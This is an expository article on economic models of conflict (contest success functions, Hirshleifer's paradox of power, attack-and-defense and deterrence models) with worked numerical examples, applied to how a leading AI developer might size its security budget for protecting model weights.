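# Production, defense and attack in conflict models, and the security budget of a leading AI developer

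## The choice between producing, protecting and taking

Conflict models are economic models of how contestants divide limited resources between producing things of value, protecting what they have produced, and trying to take what rivals have produced. The contestants may be people, tribes, firms or states. Economists built the models with farmland, armies and lawsuits in mind, but they also apply to a company that develops advanced AI, which must decide how much money and staff to devote to making its systems more capable and how much to keeping rivals from stealing or sabotaging them.

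Production is effort that creates value, which for an AI developer means work that advances capability. Defense is effort that protects one's own output and cannot take anyone else's. Attack is effort aimed at a rival's output. It is appropriation if it transfers the output to the attacker, and sabotage if it destroys or delays the output without transferring anything. The simplest models combine defense and attack into a single kind of effort, which economists call "guns".

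The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, compared the choice to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping up the opponent. The second method need not involve violence, as when one firm sabotages another. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) say such efforts differ from ordinary economic activity because the parties' costly inputs work against one another. A farmer's labor and a landlord's field combine to yield more grain, whereas one army's or litigant's spending cancels some of its opponent's. Two states that arm but never fight are therefore still in conflict under this definition.

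### Origins of the field

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to the "appropriation of goods produced by others". Economists spent most of the twentieth century studying production rather than appropriation. Stergios Skaperdas, in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, illustrates the gap with two people, Robinson, who has fish, and Xena, who has coconuts. Textbooks cover the price at which they will trade, but not the possibility that Xena will hit Robinson with a coconut and take the fish. If Robinson expected this, he would shift some effort from fishing to defense.

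*Economics of Conflict*, a handbook survey of the field (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), judges that the first economist to model the basic choice between production and appropriation was probably the Norwegian Trygve Haavelmo, in his 1954 book *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*. Haavelmo wanted to know why some countries are rich and others poor. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he rejected easy answers, such as natural resources or skill, and looked for a model in which all countries behave in roughly the same way but some still end up much richer than others. Grabbing was one of the things he included in the model.

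Haavelmo won the Nobel prize in economics in 1989, but for his work on econometrics, the statistical testing of economic theories. In 2003, Skaperdas still described his work on appropriation as almost completely ignored. Later, Moene (2012), in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution*, built grabbing into a model of development inspired by Haavelmo's book, and in 2022 the University of Oslo hosted a memorial lecture by the economist Debraj Ray on the book's theme of conflict and grabbing.

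Today's field developed from other work. Hirshleifer credits Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer with an early model of people who steal from one another, in 1974, and Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart with apparently the first model to include both offense and defense, in 1982. Steady work began a few years later, and Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the standard model to a 1988 paper by Hirshleifer, with contributions from Garfinkel in 1990, Herschel Grossman in 1991 and Skaperdas in 1992. In that model, each side splits a resource between guns and a useful good, usually called butter, and the guns then determine who gets the butter. Its best-known result is Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which the poorer side tends to improve its relative position by fighting harder.

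### Turning effort into odds

Every conflict model needs a rule that converts the two sides' efforts into an outcome. Economists call this rule a contest success function. Its result can stand for each side's chance of winning everything or for the share of the prize that each side takes; in the simple models both readings lead to the same behavior. The most common version is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980:

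p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

Here G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' guns, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the conflict, measures how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning.

Suppose the first side has 20 units of guns and the second has 10. At m = 1, the first side wins with probability 20/30, or 67%. At m = 2, the formula squares both efforts, and the probability rises to 400/500, or 80%. As m grows without limit, the probability approaches 100%. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that Lanchester's equations, a classic military model of combat, assume this extreme, in which the larger force always wins.

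Decisiveness also changes how much a small effort achieves. When m is 1 or less, each additional unit of guns adds less to the chance of winning than the unit before it. When m is above 1, each additional unit at first adds more than the one before. At m = 2, this continues until a side has about 58% of its rival's guns and a 25% chance of winning. A small effort against a much stronger opponent therefore adds very little to the chance of winning.

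In one derivation that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each side's performance is its guns multiplied by a random factor, and a higher m means that luck matters less. As of 2007, they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, even though many results depend on m. The direction in which a model's answer moves when m changes therefore deserves more trust than any particular number the model produces.

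### Equilibrium

The best amount for a contestant to spend depends on what its rival spends, so a formula for the odds is not enough to determine it. Researchers therefore solve the models for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice.

In an example with m = 1, two sides contest a prize worth 100, and each unit of guns costs 1. If the rival spends 25, a side that also spends 25 wins 50 on average and nets 25. It would net 24.4 if it spent 20, and 24.5 if it spent 30. So 25 is each side's best reply to 25.

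Equilibrium can leave both sides worse off than if they spent nothing and split the prize, which here would net each of them 50. That truce cannot hold under the ratio form, because a single unit of guns wins all 100 against an unarmed rival. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's solution, each side spends m/4 of the prize for values of m up to 1, so spending rises with m, the decisiveness of the conflict. At m = 0.5, each side spends 12.5 and nets 37.5.

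Only the contestable share, meaning the part of a contestant's output or lead that an attack could take or destroy, enters this calculation. Skaperdas and Vaidya model two groups that arm over land, only some of which is insecure. At m = 1, each group spends a quarter of the insecure land's value on arms. If 80 of the 100 units above were secure, each side would spend 5 on guns instead of 25. If the contestable share doubled in value, spending would double too.

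### When success depends on the gap

Hirshleifer thought it a crucial flaw that the ratio form rules out peace, since states do sometimes leave each other alone and do sometimes surrender. He proposed an alternative, the difference form, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(G₂ − G₁)])

The parameter k, like m in the ratio form, sets how strongly an advantage in forces affects the chance of winning. With k = 0.04, a lead of 10 units gives a 60% chance of winning whether the forces are 20 against 10 or 110 against 100. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the same lead gives a 67% chance at 20 against 10 but only 52% at 110 against 100.

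The larger difference between the two forms appears when one side has no guns. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything if its rival has any. Under the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, so arming against an unarmed rival brings a modest gain instead of the whole prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, that gain is less than the spending it requires, so both sides stay unarmed and get 50 each. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and still has a 6.7% chance of winning. Because the second side spends nothing, this is a corner equilibrium, one in which a contestant puts all or none of its resources into one use.

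The right form depends on the conflict. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons stay fully effective, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Even a victor who meets no resistance has to find the spoils and carry them off. AI development has features of both kinds of conflict. An intruder in a developer's network would have trouble finding and understanding every useful research idea. But model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are files, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. The difference form is used less than the ratio form because in several standard models it leaves no equilibrium in which each side chooses a definite amount of guns.

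### An advantage for the defender

Both formulas treat the sides alike, so equal guns mean equal odds. Often that is wrong. A defender may hold the high ground or have better technology, and one more parameter, φ (a number between 0 and 1), can capture this:

p₁ = φG₁ᵐ / (φG₁ᵐ + (1 − φ)G₂ᵐ)

If the first side is the defender and φ = 0.75, the defender wins 75% of the time when both sides have equal guns. At m = 1, the attacker needs three times the defender's guns to get even odds. At m = 2, it needs only about 1.7 times as many, so a built-in advantage protects less when the conflict is more decisive. φ does not have to favor the defender, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas say only that the defender "typically, but not always" has the advantage. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) uses this form in a model where fortifications and offensive weapons are separate purchases.

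### Why a rent-seeking contest is different

Tullock devised the ratio form to study rent-seeking, in which contestants spend resources to capture a prize that already exists, such as a subsidy or a share of a public budget. The prize in the equilibrium example was of this kind, fixed at 100 however much the two sides spent. In a production-and-conflict model, the contestants produce the prize themselves, so the more resources they put into guns, the fewer they have left for production.

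If each of the two sides has 50 units of resources and puts none into guns, they produce 100 units in total. If all output is open to capture and m = 1, each side in equilibrium again puts 25 units into guns, so together they produce 50 and each gets 25.

Spending and payoffs are the same as before because two effects cancel at m = 1. A side that gives up a unit of butter to make guns loses only half a unit, since it expected to lose the other half to its rival anyway, and this encourages spending on guns. But the prize is also half as large, which discourages it. The effects do not cancel at other values of m. At m = 0.5, each side spends 16.7 on guns in the production model, against 12.5 for the fixed prize. Even at m = 1, spending on guns is higher relative to the prize, with 50 units of guns for 50 units of output, compared with 50 for a fixed prize of 100. Neary (1997), in *A comparison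 of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict*, also found that conflict models usually involve greater relative spending on redistribution where the two can be compared.

The models' results differ more when a third contestant joins. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, stresses that a newcomer to a production model adds to the total being fought over, while a newcomer to a rent-seeking contest only competes for the existing prize. In his formulas for m = 1, a third rival for a fixed prize of 100 cuts each side's spending from 25 to 22 and its payoff from 25 to 11. A third producer with 50 units of its own raises each side's guns from 25 to 33, because there is more to fight over, and lowers its payoff only from 25 to 17.

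A bid for a single government contract is rent-seeking. An AI developer's security problem is closer to the production model, because rivals want things that developers build, and an engineer who moves to security stops adding to capability. The fit is imperfect because a developer whose weights are stolen, unlike a farmer whose grain is stolen, still has the model but loses the advantage of being the only one with it. The simple conflict models, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, therefore describe a developer's lead better than they describe its AI models.

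With that caveat, the table below shows how the terms apply to AI. The AI column includes distillation, training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities. RAND's five security levels, which rate how capable an attacker a developer can keep away from its model weights, belong entirely to the defense row.

| | Farmer | State | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Sowing and harvesting | Building up the civilian economy | Research and training that advance capability |
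| Defense | Fences and a locked granary | Fortifications and air defenses | Access controls and network security around model weights |
| Appropriation | Taking a neighbor's grain or land | Seizing territory or oil fields | Stealing a rival's model weights, or distilling its model without permission |
| Sabotage | Burning a neighbor's crop | Bombing a rival's factories | Corrupting a rival's training runs or disabling its data centers |

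## When the same weapons serve attack and defense

In the simplest model where contestants produce what they fight over, guns are the only conflict effort. Hirshleifer's *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988) treats effort to seize a rival's resources and effort to resist seizure as one activity. This assumption fits an army, which can hold a border or cross it, better than a lock on a granary, which only defends. The simplification gives the model an exact solution. In that solution, a side with a smaller budget does not necessarily end up with less than its rival, and a side with higher productivity tends to end up with a smaller share.

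### The benchmark model

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, each side starts with a budget of resources, R₁ or R₂, and divides it between guns and production. One unit of resources makes one gun, whichever side makes it. In production, a unit yields β₁ units of output for the first side and β₂ for the second, so β measures productivity. Total output is

B = β₁(R₁ − G₁) + β₂(R₂ − G₂)

All output goes into a common pool, and the ratio-form contest success function determines who gets it. The first side's expected payoff is therefore p₁B, where p₁ is its chance of winning, which its guns raise, and B is total output, which its guns lower.

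Suppose the first side considers one more gun. Under the ratio form, a small addition to its guns raises its chance of winning at a rate of mp₁p₂/G₁, so the expected gain is that rate times B. The gun also costs β₁ units of output. But the side would have kept those units only if it won, so the expected loss is p₁β₁. At the best choice the gain equals the loss:

mp₁p₂B / G₁ = p₁β₁, which simplifies to β₁G₁ = mp₂B

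The left side of the simplified equation is the output the first side gives up to arm. The right side is m times the output it expects to lose to its rival. The same reasoning for the second side gives β₂G₂ = mp₁B.

Adding the two equations gives the total cost of arming. Since p₁ and p₂ sum to 1, the two sides together forgo mB units of output. What they produce and what they forgo must add up to what they could have produced without guns, so

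B = (β₁R₁ + β₂R₂) / (1 + m)

Arming therefore uses a fraction m/(m + 1) of potential output, or a third at m = 0.5 and half at m = 1.

If the two sides have the same budget R and a productivity of 1, each wins half the time, and the equations give

G = mR / (m + 1)

With budgets of 100 and m = 1, each side buys 50 guns, total output is 100, and each expects 50. Neither side can do better by changing only its own number of guns. If one side bought 60, it would win 54.5% of the time, but output would fall to 90, so it would expect 49.1. If it bought 40, output would rise to 110, but its chance of winning would fall to 44.4%, so it would expect 48.9.

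### The paradox of power

If the budgets differ but productivity stays at 1 for both sides, the equations become G₁ = mp₂B and G₂ = mp₁B. Suppose the first side had more guns. It would be more likely to win, so p₂ would be below one half, and the equations would then give it fewer guns than its rival, a contradiction. The two sides must therefore buy the same number of guns, and that number depends only on their average budget.

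If the budgets are 120 and 80 and m = 1, the average budget is 100, so each side again buys 50 guns. The richer side has 70 units left for production and the poorer side has 30. Together they produce 100, and each expects to get 50, so the richer side's initial three-to-two advantage disappears.

When the two sides hold equal guns, one more gun raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount and removes one unit from the shared pool, whatever the side's budget. The richer side puts its additional resources into production, which adds to a pool that its rival wins half the time. The poorer side spends a larger share of its budget on guns, 63% against 42%. Hirshleifer (1991) meant this when he said in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders rationally fight harder. He used the idea to explain, among other things, why politics so often moves income from the rich to the poor.

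Caruso's *A Survey of Theoretical Economic Models of Conflict* describes Hirshleifer's two forms of the paradox. In the strong form, the two sides end up with equal incomes despite unequal budgets. In the weak form, the richer side ends up ahead, but by a smaller proportion than it started with.

The strong form holds only if the poorer side can afford as many guns as its rival. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's solution, that requires its budget to exceed m/(2 + m) of the richer side's budget, or one third at m = 1. Below that level, the poorer side puts everything into guns and still cannot match its rival. If the budgets are 160 and 40, for example, the poorer side buys 40 guns and produces nothing, and the richer side's best reply is to buy 49. The richer side then expects 61 units of output and the poorer side 49, so the richer side has 4 times the budget but only about 1.2 times the expected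 income. The poorer side also expects more than the 40 units it could have produced in complete security.

Greater decisiveness works against the poorer side. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to its rival only when decisiveness is sufficiently high. The equations above give the following results for moderate and for large inequality:

| Budgets | m | Guns | Expected payoffs | Budget ratio | Payoff ratio |
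|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 120 and 80 | 2 | 67 and 67 | 33 and 33 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 120 and 80 | 4 | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 160 and 40 | 1 | 49 and 40 | 61 and 49 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 160 and 40 | 2 | 61 and 40 | 69 and 30 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 160 and 40 | 4 | 61 and 40 | 84 and 15 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

With budgets of 160 and 40, even the weak form fails at m = 4, where the richer side starts 4 times as rich as its rival and ends up 5.5 times as well off. With 120 and 80, the strong form holds up to m = 4, but by then the poorer side spends its whole budget on guns, and the two sides share only 40 units of output out of a possible 200. Beyond m = 4, the poorer side cannot match the richer side's guns, and the richer side ends up better off.

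High decisiveness and great inequality therefore reinforce each other in undoing the paradox. A rich contestant can expect to keep most of what it has if its rival is much poorer and small advantages settle the outcome, but it has little reason to expect its budget to protect it from a rival that is only somewhat poorer.

### Why better producers receive less

A contestant can be ahead because it has more resources or because it uses them better. The model treats these two advantages very differently.

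Suppose both sides have budgets of 100, but the first has a productivity of 4 and the second a productivity of 1. Without guns, they would produce 400 and 100. Dividing one side's equation by the other's gives their relative spending:

G₂ / G₁ = (β₁ / β₂)^(1/(m + 1))

At m = 1, the exponent is one half, so when one producer is four times as productive as the other, the weaker one buys twice as many guns, 83.3 against 41.7. The better producer therefore wins one third of the time. It made 233 of the 250 units of output but expects to get 83.3, while its rival expects 166.7.

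The reason is that the better producer gives up 4 units of output for each gun, while its rival gives up only 1. If both sides had the same number of guns, one more would bring either side the same expected gain, but only the weaker producer would find it worth the lost output. The better producer is better off staying in production, even though much of what it makes ends up with its rival. Economists describe this as comparative advantage, meaning that each side specializes in the activity for which it gives up less, which for the weaker producer in this model is fighting.

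Higher productivity still benefits the side that has it, at least in this example. If the first side also had a productivity of 1, both would expect 50. Raising its productivity to 4 adds 150 units to total output but lifts its own expected payoff by only 33. The other 117 units go to the rival, whose productivity hasn't changed, so the first side has less incentive to innovate.

Skaperdas published the result in 1992, and Skaperdas and Syropoulos extended it to a more general model in *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (1997). They found that various improvements in a side's productivity reduce its share of income, while a larger initial budget raises it. In the benchmark, budgets do not affect the division as long as both sides can afford the guns they want.

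Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the pattern in much of human history, in which kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who grew their food. They suggest a similar tendency may exist inside modern organizations, where employees can spend time on useful work or on influencing whoever distributes the rewards. Skaperdas and Vaidya caution that it is only a tendency and the better-paid side may also be the better producer in absolute terms. Historical examples of rich warriors and poor peasants cannot show how strong the effect is, because the two groups also differed in many other ways, including their legal rights and whether they were allowed to carry weapons.

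### Where the results break down

The strong form of the paradox relies on output being a simple sum, so that a unit from either side adds the same amount however much the other side contributes. Hirshleifer's own model allowed for inputs that are more valuable in combination. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a worked implementation of that model in code, writes output as

B = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

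Here E₁ and E₂ are the resources the two sides put into production, A is overall productivity, and s measures complementarity, the degree to which each side's input makes the other's more useful. At s = 1 the formula is a simple sum. Trade between two countries, for example, would raise s.

With budgets of 120 and 80 again, and m = 1, A = 1 and s = 2, the richer side now buys about 53 guns and the poorer side about 45, so the richer side wins 54% of the time. The richer side also puts more into production, where its last unit adds less to output than its rival's last unit does, so it gives up less output to buy another gun. The strong form fails, but the weak form still holds, since the richer side held 60% of the resources and expects 54% of the output.

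Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that risk aversion, like complementarity, can make the richer side more likely to win, but this depends on how risk enters the model. If the winner takes the entire pool, the loser gets nothing, and both sides have the same attitude to risk, they still choose equal amounts of guns even if one is richer. Budgets then matter only if the sides also differ in some other way, such as in their wealth outside the contest.

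The weaker producer has the advantage only if skill in production doesn't carry over to making guns. Suppose it does, so the better producer in the earlier example can turn a unit of resources into either 4 units of output or 4 guns. Each side then gives up one unit of output for every gun it makes. The weaker producer uses all its resources to make 100 guns, while the better producer makes 124 with less than a third of its resources. The better producer now wins 55% of the time, up from 33%. In AI, skill may well carry over, since a developer can use a more capable model for hacking and network security as well as for research.

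Skaperdas and Syropoulos found that their results also hold for two groups whose members each choose for themselves, provided that no member leaves the fighting to the others. But people may also fight over resources within their own group while their government taxes them to pay for conflict with other groups over territory. In that case, less productive members still have an advantage within each group, because they give up less output when they fight. Between groups, the more productive one has the advantage, because it has more output to tax and can buy more weapons. If every group spends the same fraction of its output on arms, a group that produces four times as much will have four times as many guns. The paradox of power can therefore hold within groups but not between them, which would explain why warriors lived better than farmers while richer societies usually conquered poorer ones.

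In an AI race, two developers that compete for the same engineers and investment, and defend themselves with similar tools, could resemble two groups more than two individuals. A developer with higher revenue can hire more security staff while giving up less research, whereas the budget in the benchmark is fixed and does not grow with success in production.

### When a side stays unarmed

Under the ratio form both sides arm, but under the difference form one or both may stay unarmed. In the 1992 paper, as Caruso summarizes it, Skaperdas found three kinds of equilibrium: neither side arms, only one does, or both do. Peace is more likely when guns have little effect on the odds of winning and the two sides are similarly productive.

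A small calculation with the difference form shows why similarity between the sides matters. With k at 0.006, even a lead of 100 guns gives only a 65% chance of winning. If both sides have budgets of 100 and productivity of 1, the first gun raises a side's expected payoff by 0.3 units through a better chance of winning and lowers it by 0.5 through lost production. Neither side buys any, and each gets 100 units. If one side's productivity rises to 4, the pool grows to 500 units and guns become worth buying, but only for the other side. That side buys 74, and the better producer, with none, expects 39% of the output.

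That outcome is peaceful in the sense that only one side arms, but it is unequal, and Skaperdas described it as cooperation consistent with one side dominating the other. It also suggests that a laggard may arm simply because the leader has improved, which gives the laggard more to take. This can happen without hostility or any change in the laggard's own position.

Total wealth has a similar effect. In the example with equal productivity, doubling both budgets to 200 doubles the gain from the first gun to 0.6 while its cost stays at 0.5, so peace breaks down. In Neary's model, which Caruso also surveys, the two sides likewise leave each other alone when their combined wealth is very small. Neary called this a communal equilibrium, and it runs against the common view that scarcity causes conflict. At the opposite extreme, which he called banditry, the poorer side spends everything on guns,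 as it did above with budgets of 160 and 40. But his results depend on the production function, and banditry does not occur with some of the standard complementary forms.

### Agreements under the threat of war

Once fighting destroys something, fighting for the whole pool is no longer equivalent to dividing it peacefully. Both sides then have a reason to settle, and they might arm less if they know they will settle.

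Whether they do depends on the terms. In the earlier example, with budgets of 120 and 80 and m = 1, suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of output. If the sides expect to fight, each still buys 50 guns, because destruction reduces the value of a better chance of winning and the value of the butter given up for guns by the same proportion. Each side's expected payoff falls from 50 to 40.

If the sides instead agree to divide output according to their chances of winning, nothing is destroyed and each gets 50. But more guns still bring a larger share, at the same rate as before, so each side again buys 50 guns. The agreement saves the output that war would have destroyed, but not the output that arming uses up. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, where the sides contest a fixed income, such an agreement increases arming, because there is more to divide when nobody fights. With 100 units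 at stake, m = 1 and a fifth lost in war, each side would spend 20 if it expected to fight and 25 if it expected to settle.

Both sides do better under a different rule, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas call splitting the surplus. Each side takes what it would expect from war, and they divide equally what they save by avoiding it. In the production example, guns then determine the division of only 80% of output, and the remaining 20% is split equally. Each side buys 44 guns instead of 50 and gets 56 units of output. The more destructive a war would be, the less output is divided according to guns and the fewer guns each side buys.

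Taken further, this logic suggests that the two sides should ignore guns and divide everything equally. Skaperdas and Vaidya examine this norm using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "cross-my-heart" society, in which promises bind perfectly. If promises are not binding and fighting destroys only a fifth of a contested income of 100, a side that secretly buys one gun can attack its unarmed rival and take about 80, instead of the 50 it would get from sharing. In their model, the norm can last only if fighting destroys at least half of what is contested. If fighting destroys a fifth, the agreement must leave at least 20% of the income to be divided according to how many guns each side has. Each side then spends 5 on guns, far less than the 25 it would spend if guns decided the whole division.

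Enforceable limits on arming therefore matter more than the promise not to fight. Two AI developers could agree not to steal from each other and still spend heavily on the ability to do so, either as insurance or to get better terms in their next negotiation.

Even a settlement that is better for both sides today may not last if victory would remove the rival permanently. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a second period to a contest over a fixed resource. After a settlement, both sides must arm again in the second period. After a war, the winner has no rival and needs no guns, although the destruction carries over into that period. When the two periods matter equally and m = 1, both sides prefer war if it would destroy less than 20% of the resource. At m = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 11%. Caring more about the future makes war more attractive here, contrary to the usual finding that people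 who expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate. If a defeated rival could recover quickly, the winner would have to rearm and the benefit of fighting would shrink.

### What if most output is safe?

Each of the equations above assumes that all income goes into a common pool that either side can capture, as Heley notes of Hirshleifer's model. A farmer who harvests 70 units has no better claim to them than the neighbor who harvested 30.

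Few contests are like that, and relaxing the assumption changes the amounts dramatically. Let c be the contestable share of each side's output. With equal budgets R, productivity of 1 and m = 1, the solution becomes

G = cR / 2

At c = 1 this gives the benchmark result of 50 guns from a budget of 100. At c = 0.2 each side buys 10 guns and ends up with 90 units of output. Each side buys fewer guns because it would have safely kept most of the output it gives up to buy them, and because there is less to win.

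The effect on the better producer is even larger. With productivities of 4 and 1 and all output contestable, it expected 83 of 250 units, or a third. If only a fifth of output is contestable, it buys about 5 guns and its rival about 17. It wins the contestable pool 22% of the time, less often than before, because it has even less reason to shift resources from production to guns. Yet it expects 325 of 464 units, or 70%.

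So the weaker producer's advantage in fighting grows, but it mostly stops mattering for the final division. In a technology race, the size of the contestable share therefore matters more than who would win a contest over it. An AI developer's model weights are contestable because they can be stolen, but a thief who copies them does not get the developer's data centers or customer contracts. How much of its lead the weights represent is an empirical question, and the answer can change each time the developer trains a new model.

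## When defense and attack are separate purchases

In the models so far, the same guns serve for both attack and defense. Grossman and Kim separated offensive weapons from fortifications and focused on what they called a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody buys offensive weapons and every claim to property is fully secure. The ratio form rules out such an equilibrium when guns serve both purposes.

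Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, measures the security of a claim by the fraction of it that the owner keeps:

p = 1 / (1 + θg/h)

Here h is the owner's defense and g is the rival's attack. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is how effective a unit of attack is compared with a unit of defense.

Suppose the claim is worth 100, each unit of defense or attack costs 1, and θ is 0.2. If the owner has already bought 20 units of defense, the rival's first unit of attack would capture about 1% of the claim, which is worth no more than the unit costs. Further units would capture even less, so the rival buys none, and the owner has paid 20 to keep all 100. This is deterrence: defense strong enough that the rival chooses not to attack. In this example, deterrence costs θ times the value of the claim, so it is cheap when attack is ineffective but would cost almost as much as the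 claim itself if θ were close to 1.

According to Grossman, the nonaggressive equilibrium depends on attack being relatively ineffective and on owners choosing their defenses first and irreversibly. The order matters even when θ is low. If both sides in the example chose at the same time, each would spend 13.9. The owner would keep 83.3 on average, or 69.4 after subtracting defense spending, compared with 80 under deterrence.

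Simultaneous choices are even more wasteful when each side can attack the other's claim. In Grossman's solution with θ at 0.5, and with resources and labor equally important in production, each side puts about 15% of its time into defense and another 15% into attack. Each loses a third of its own claim and captures a third of the other's, so both end up with as much as they started with.

Grossman points out that most property goes unchallenged most of the time. Almost everyone locks their doors, and few people commit burglary. He considers other explanations for this, including a fixed cost of mounting any attack, laws and norms that protect owners, and the prospect that the two sides will meet again. He doubts that any of these explains every case, since property is sometimes secure without them.

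### One side attacks and the other defends

In many conflicts only one side has anything worth taking. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, model this situation. The defender has a budget R₁ and buys D units of defense at a cost of d each. The attacker has a budget R₂ and buys A units of attack at a cost of a each. Both put the rest into production. If the attack succeeds, which happens with probability A/(A + D), the attacker takes all of the defender's output. The attacker's own output is never at risk. The expected payoffs are

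Defender: (R₁ − dD) × D/(A + D)

Attacker: (R₂ − aA) + (R₁ − dD) × A/(A + D)

An extra unit of defense makes the defender more likely to keep its output but leaves it with less output to keep. As in the benchmark model, it counts only the part of the lost output that it would have kept. Writing q for the attack's chance of success, the two sides' best choices satisfy

dD = q(R₁ − dD) and aA = (1 − q)dD

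The defender's spending on defense therefore equals the output it expects to lose. The attacker spends less, because 1 − q is less than 1.

If a defender has a budget of 1, an attacker has a budget of 1.5, and unit costs are 1 for both, then in equilibrium the defender buys 0.276 units of defense and produces 0.724. The attacker buys 0.171 units of attack and succeeds 38% of the time. The defender's expected payoff is 0.447, and the attacker gains 0.106 after paying for its attack. The defender is 0.553 worse off than if it were safe, which is more than five times what the attacker gains.

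The published solution gives different numbers because it contains an algebraic error. Chowdhury and Topolyan's formula for the attacker's effort yields 0.309, which would leave the defender with 0.342 and the attacker with a gain of 0.073. That cannot be an equilibrium, because against 0.276 units of defense the attacker could raise its gain to 0.106 by cutting its effort to 0.171. The paper's conditions for each side's best choice are correct, and solving them gives this lower effort.

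The error also affects one of the paper's main results, that the defender makes more effort than the attacker only if its unit cost is below three quarters of the attacker's. The correct cutoff is twice the attacker's unit cost. Both cutoffs compare units of effort. The equations above show that the defender spends more money than the attacker whatever the unit costs. This is because the attacker's own output is safe, so it bears the full cost of each unit, while part of the defender's cost comes out of output it would have lost anyway.

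Earlier theories attributed heavy spending by defenders to loss aversion, or to networks in which an attacker needs to break only one link. Chowdhury and Topolyan argued that neither is needed to explain it, and the correction strengthens their argument. They use the model to interpret Ukraine's military effort against Russia, among other conflicts.

### Attackers that produce nothing

A poor attacker may put its whole budget into attack. In the corrected solution with equal unit costs, this happens when the attacker's budget is less than about 17% of the defender's. Chowdhury and Topolyan compare attackers in this corner equilibrium to bandits, mercenaries and hackers who live entirely from hacking. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Predation and production*, cite the Vikings and the Mongols, who seem to have been pure predators at some stages of their history. They also quote Adam Smith's remark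 that an industrious and wealthy nation is "of all nations the most likely to be attacked".

In one of Chowdhury and Topolyan's examples, the defender has 8 units of resources and the attacker has 1. The attacker spends everything on attack. The defender spends 2 units on defense, produces 6, and loses that output a third of the time. The attacker therefore expects to gain 2 units, twice what it could have produced.

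A wealthier defender is safer against a small gang of thieves but also more profitable to rob. If the defender's budget grew to 15, it would buy 3 units of defense and produce 12. The attack would then succeed only a quarter of the time, but the attacker's expected gain would rise from 2 to 3 because there would be more to take.

### The advantage of moving first

In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, the two sides choose at the same time. The same payoffs can also be used to work out what happens if the defender chooses first, the attacker sees the choice, and the defender cannot reverse it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and a formal model of AI security uses one.

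The attacker stays away if even its first unit of attack would gain no more than it costs. That requires

D ≥ R₁ / (a + d)

In the example with a budget of 1 and unit costs of 1, this means 0.5 units of defense. The defender then produces 0.5 and keeps all of it, compared with an expected 0.447 when the two sides choose at the same time. It spends 81% more on defense than in that case and ends up 12% better off. The extra spending helps by making an attack less likely to succeed and by leaving less output to take.

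Deterrence is not always worth its price. If the defender spends less and accepts some attack, the attacker's best reply leaves it with an expected payoff of

√(aD(R₁ − dD))

This is highest when the defender spends half its budget on defense. If a unit of defense costs no more than a unit of attack, however, half the budget is at least enough to deter the attacker completely, and the defender should spend only as much as deterrence requires. If a unit of defense costs more than a unit of attack, deterrence would take more than half the budget, and the defender does better by tolerating some attack.

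For example, if a unit of defense costs 4 and a unit of attack costs 1, deterrence takes 0.8 of a budget of 1 and leaves 0.2. Spending only 0.5 on defense lets the attack succeed half the time but raises the expected payoff to 0.25.

The table compares moving first with moving simultaneously when the defender's budget is 1 and the attacker can afford as much attack as it wants.

| Unit cost of defense relative to attack | Simultaneous: defense spending | Simultaneous: attack succeeds | Simultaneous: defender's payoff | Defender first: defense spending | Defender first: attack succeeds | Defender first: defender's payoff |
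|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.71 | 0.20 | No attack | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.33 | No attack | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 38% | 0.45 | 0.50 | No attack | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 61% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |

Moving first helps most when defense is cheap and hardly at all when it is expensive. The table also shows that a large security budget is not a sign of good security. The defender in the bottom row spends half its resources and still loses half the contests, while the defender in the top row spends a fifth and faces no attack.

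### When tolerating some attack is better

The cutoff at equal unit costs applies only if an attack could take all of the defender's output. When some output is safe, each unit of defense uses up resources that would mostly have produced safe output, so deterrence has to be cheaper to be worthwhile. With c again standing for the contestable share, the same calculation favors deterrence only if

d/a ≤ 1 / (2 − c)

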